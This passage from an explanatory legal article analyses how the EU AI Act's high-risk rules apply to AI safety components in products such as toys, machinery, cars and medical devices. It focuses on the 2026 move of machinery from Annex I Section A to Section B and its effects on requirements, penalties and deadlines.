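For example, an electric oven with Wi-Fi might have an AI system that watches the food through a camera and cuts the power when it detects smoke. The AI system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent fires. The manufacturer uses a new kind of radio module that no harmonised standard covers, so it needs a notified body to assess compliance with the spectrum requirements. The manufacturer assesses the oven's safety itself, as the law allows. Under Article 6(1c), the notified body's assessment does not count, so the AI system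 is not high-risk.

The same smoke detector would be high-risk in a gas oven, because gas appliance law requires assessment by a notified body for safety reasons, whatever radio module the oven uses.

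## What classification leads to: the two lists of product laws

A toy car that brakes by itself and a family car with AI lane assistance can both contain high-risk AI under Article 6(1). From August 2028 the toy manufacturer will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but the carmaker will not, because Annex I lists the laws on toys and cars in different sections.

Section A now contains eleven laws. They cover toys, recreational boats, lifts, cableways, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Section B covers cars, motorcycles, tractors, aircraft, aviation security, ships' equipment, railways and, since July 2026, machinery.

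### Section A: the requirements apply directly

For Section A products, Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act apply directly. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, train the system on suitable data, document it, build in automatic logging, write instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also have a quality management system, monitor the AI system after sale, and report serious incidents. A manufacturer that sells a safety component in its product under its own name counts as the provider.

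The toy manufacturer would have to show, for instance, that the images used to train the braking system include small children and images taken in poor light. Toy law requires the car to be safe but has no general rule about training data.

The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in toy law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. There is no separate AI certificate. A notified body that takes part can examine both the toy and the AI if it has shown the necessary competence. Notified bodies under Section A laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

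### Section B: the requirements arrive through other laws

Under Article 2(2), most of the AI Act does not apply to Section B products. The exceptions are the classification rule, a new Article 60a that lets member states allow testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend the product laws. These amendments require the Commission to take the AI requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules for vehicles, aircraft or trains. The 2026 regulation extended this obligation to seven more articles of aviation law.

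Until the Commission adopts such rules, lane assistance is classified as high-risk, but only vehicle law governs its safety. The EU expects the sectoral laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", according to the 2026 preamble, but sets no date. The Commission could also take a requirement into account and decide that it does not suit aircraft.

Machinery is in Section B, but on stricter terms than the other products there:

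| | Section A | Machinery | Rest of Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, once amended | Sectoral rules, once adopted |
| The Commission's task | None needed for them to apply | Ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected" | Take them "into account" |
| Date | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 | None |

### Why machinery moved

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to abolish Section A and move all its laws to Section B. Under Parliament's text, the AI requirements would automatically have counted as essential requirements under each product law, and the Commission could not have gone beyond them. The final compromise, which Parliament adopted by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, moved only machinery and replaced the automatic mechanism with a task for the Commission.

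The reasons given in Recital 42 are that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps" and that the specific nature of the sector justifies a simpler framework. The recital does not identify any overlapping requirements, and Recital 37 of the same regulation even describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them".

Both recitals can be partly right. A press builder already assesses risks and compiles a technical file, and the Machinery Regulation has its own rules on software, autonomous behaviour and cybersecurity, so doing similar work under a second law is a real burden. But the Machinery Regulation has no general equivalent of the AI Act's rule on training data, so simply dropping the AI Act would have lowered protection.

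The Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power that existing law gives it. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act's.

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. It had apparently published no draft by early December 2026.

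Manufacturers will also need standards for the new requirements. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to conform with the corresponding machinery requirements. This helps only once those AI Act standards or specifications exist. The delegated acts are still needed, because a manufacturer cannot show conformity with requirements that have not yet been adopted.

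### Duplicate rules or a gap in protection?

The argument for the transfer is that two sets of rules cost more without making anyone safer. Parliament argued in March that parallel rules could create legal uncertainty and put European companies at a competitive disadvantage. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, adds that manufacturers should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

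That last benefit is limited, because Section A already makes the AI requirements part of the product's own assessment. Any savings would have to come from fewer overlapping requirements and documents. The transfer could save press builders substantial work if the Commission adapts the AI Act's articles to the risk assessment they already do. If it just copies the articles into Annex III, builders will have much the same duties under a different law.

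industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called the May agreement "a dangerous turning point". It argues that the strictest safeguards will no longer apply automatically to machinery, and predicts a regulatory gap, legal uncertainty and fragmented enforcement. It also sees a pattern, since the 2023 negotiations on the Machinery Regulation cut the number of categories subject to third-party assessment from 25 to six. (Those six always need a notified body, but on the Commission's reading of Article 6(1) they are not the only categories that count.)

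The objection about automatic protection is a good one. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the requirements would have applied on 2 August 2028 without any action by the Commission. Now they apply only if the Commission acts, and the regulation contains no fallback. The delegated act may also be late, since the Commission's classification guidelines for the AI Act were due in February 2026 and it published only a draft in May. If the act is late, builders of presses must still show that control-system faults do not create hazards, but they would have no specific duties on matters such as training data.

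Moving machinery from Section A to Section B fragments enforcement only in part. It need not change who inspects a press, because sectoral authorities also supervise AI in Section A products, but it does change the penalties. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's duties, but under Article 2(2) these fines do not apply to Section B products. The Machinery Regulation leaves the size of penalties to each member state.

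Even if the Commission adopts the delegated act on time and includes everything it must, it may still leave out the AI Act's duties for employers and other users of high-risk AI. Under the AI Act, a factory must inform workers and their representatives before giving the workers protective equipment that contains high-risk AI. It has no such duty under the Act when it installs an AI-controlled press, although workplace safety law has its own rules on consulting workers.

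Article 25 requires suppliers of AI components to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. The article does not apply to machinery either, so a press manufacturer that buys its AI will have to negotiate for that information and help without being able to rely on the Act.

EUROGIP concludes that the effect of the transfer will depend on the content of the delegated acts. That is true of the technical requirements, but the differences in penalties and employers' duties follow from Article 2(2) itself.

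### Do the 2026 limits on classification apply to machinery?

Amended Article 2(2) provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to high-risk AI in Section B products. It does not list Article 6(1a) to (1c). Those paragraphs exclude certain convenience functions, bring back those whose failure would endanger health and safety, and disregard third-party assessments unrelated to health and safety. On a literal reading, they seem not to apply to machinery, cars or aircraft.

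The literal reading has some force, because the same regulation created the three paragraphs and rewrote the list. The legislators added Article 60a and could easily have written "Article 6(1) to (1c)" as well.

The better reading is still that the limits apply. Article 2(2) concerns systems already "classified as high-risk AI systems in accordance with Article 6(1)", so a provider has to classify its system before Article 2(2)'s list of applicable provisions becomes relevant. Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation, including paragraph 1", and Article 6(1c) sets out when a product meets a condition in paragraph 1. Both govern how Article 6(1) applies, and Article 6(1) is on the list.

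The literal reading would also exclude Article 3, which Article 2(2) does not list either, yet nobody can apply Article 6(1) without a definition of "safety component". The Commission's draft guidelines use the definition in Article 3(14) for lane assistance, which is a Section B case. The new aviation provisions likewise refer to safety components "within the meaning of" the AI Act as a whole.

The answer makes little practical difference. As with the leaking boiler, Article 6(1a) can affect only systems whose failure endangers property but not people, such as an optimiser that could ruin an expensive press tool. Systems whose failure could injure a worker are safety components on either reading. Article 6(1c) matters mainly for products with radio modules, and radio equipment law is in Section A, where Article 2(2) has no effect.

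### Removing overlaps within Section A

The laws for the other Section A industries were not transferred, but Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if a Section A law already provides equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. The limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems and duties concerned.

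For example, if medical device law required a risk management process as thorough as the one in Article 9, the Commission could exempt device manufacturers from all or part of that article. Device law also requires clinical evidence, but the Commission could exempt manufacturers from the rule on training data only if that evidence protected patients as well as the rule does against problems such as a model performing worse on one group.

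Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the AI requirements, whereas the machinery acts are needed to introduce them. If the Commission is late under Article 2(13), all the AI requirements apply to lifts and toys, and manufacturers pay for any overlap. Workers bear the risk if the machinery acts are late, because the AI requirements do not apply to machinery until then. Even if the Commission acts on time, Article 2(13) will bring little relief if Recital 37 is right that the AI Act duplicates nothing, since there will be few duties to limit.

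The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can fit the AI Act's risk and quality management duties into their existing systems. The guidelines would reduce paperwork without removing any requirement.

### Dates and standards

The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III apply earlier, from 2 December 2027. The amendments to the Section B laws have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission can already start work on the sectoral rules.

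If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the AI system's design. A lift company could therefore launch an AI door controller in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

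Press builders may not benefit from the grace period in the same way, because it is an exemption from the AI Act and their AI requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts include a similar exemption, each new press will probably have to meet those requirements.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, according to European Parliament Research. They then missed a second deadline in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The Commission must also request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. According to the preamble, these are expected to build on published AI standards, but most AI standards have not been published yet.

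### Will medical devices be next?

Medical devices remain in Section A for now. Industry associations lobbied for a transfer and Parliament supported it, but the May 2026 agreement did not move them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports. The Commission published a separate proposal to move them on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the proposal "a disruptive shift" and warns that complying with both laws would delay products.

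MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. It argues that the manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check. But Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the device assessment, so there is no separate pathway for such software. The industry's argument about overlapping requirements is stronger, though Article 2(13) could address the overlap without moving device law to the other list.

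Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to Parliament's earlier plan, arguing that devices would keep the high-risk label without "meaningful high-risk obligations". This overstates the effect of the text Parliament adopted, which would have carried Articles 8 to 15 into device law automatically. The objection would be much stronger against a version that only required the Commission to take those articles into account. Under either version, hospitals' duties as users of high-risk AI would end unless another law replaced them.

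Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the committee adopted its position. The testing association TÜV-Verband responded that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that some form of the transfer survived. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council must also agree. Unless the reform becomes law in time, the manufacturer of a program that searches X-ray images for tumours will have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly from August 2028.
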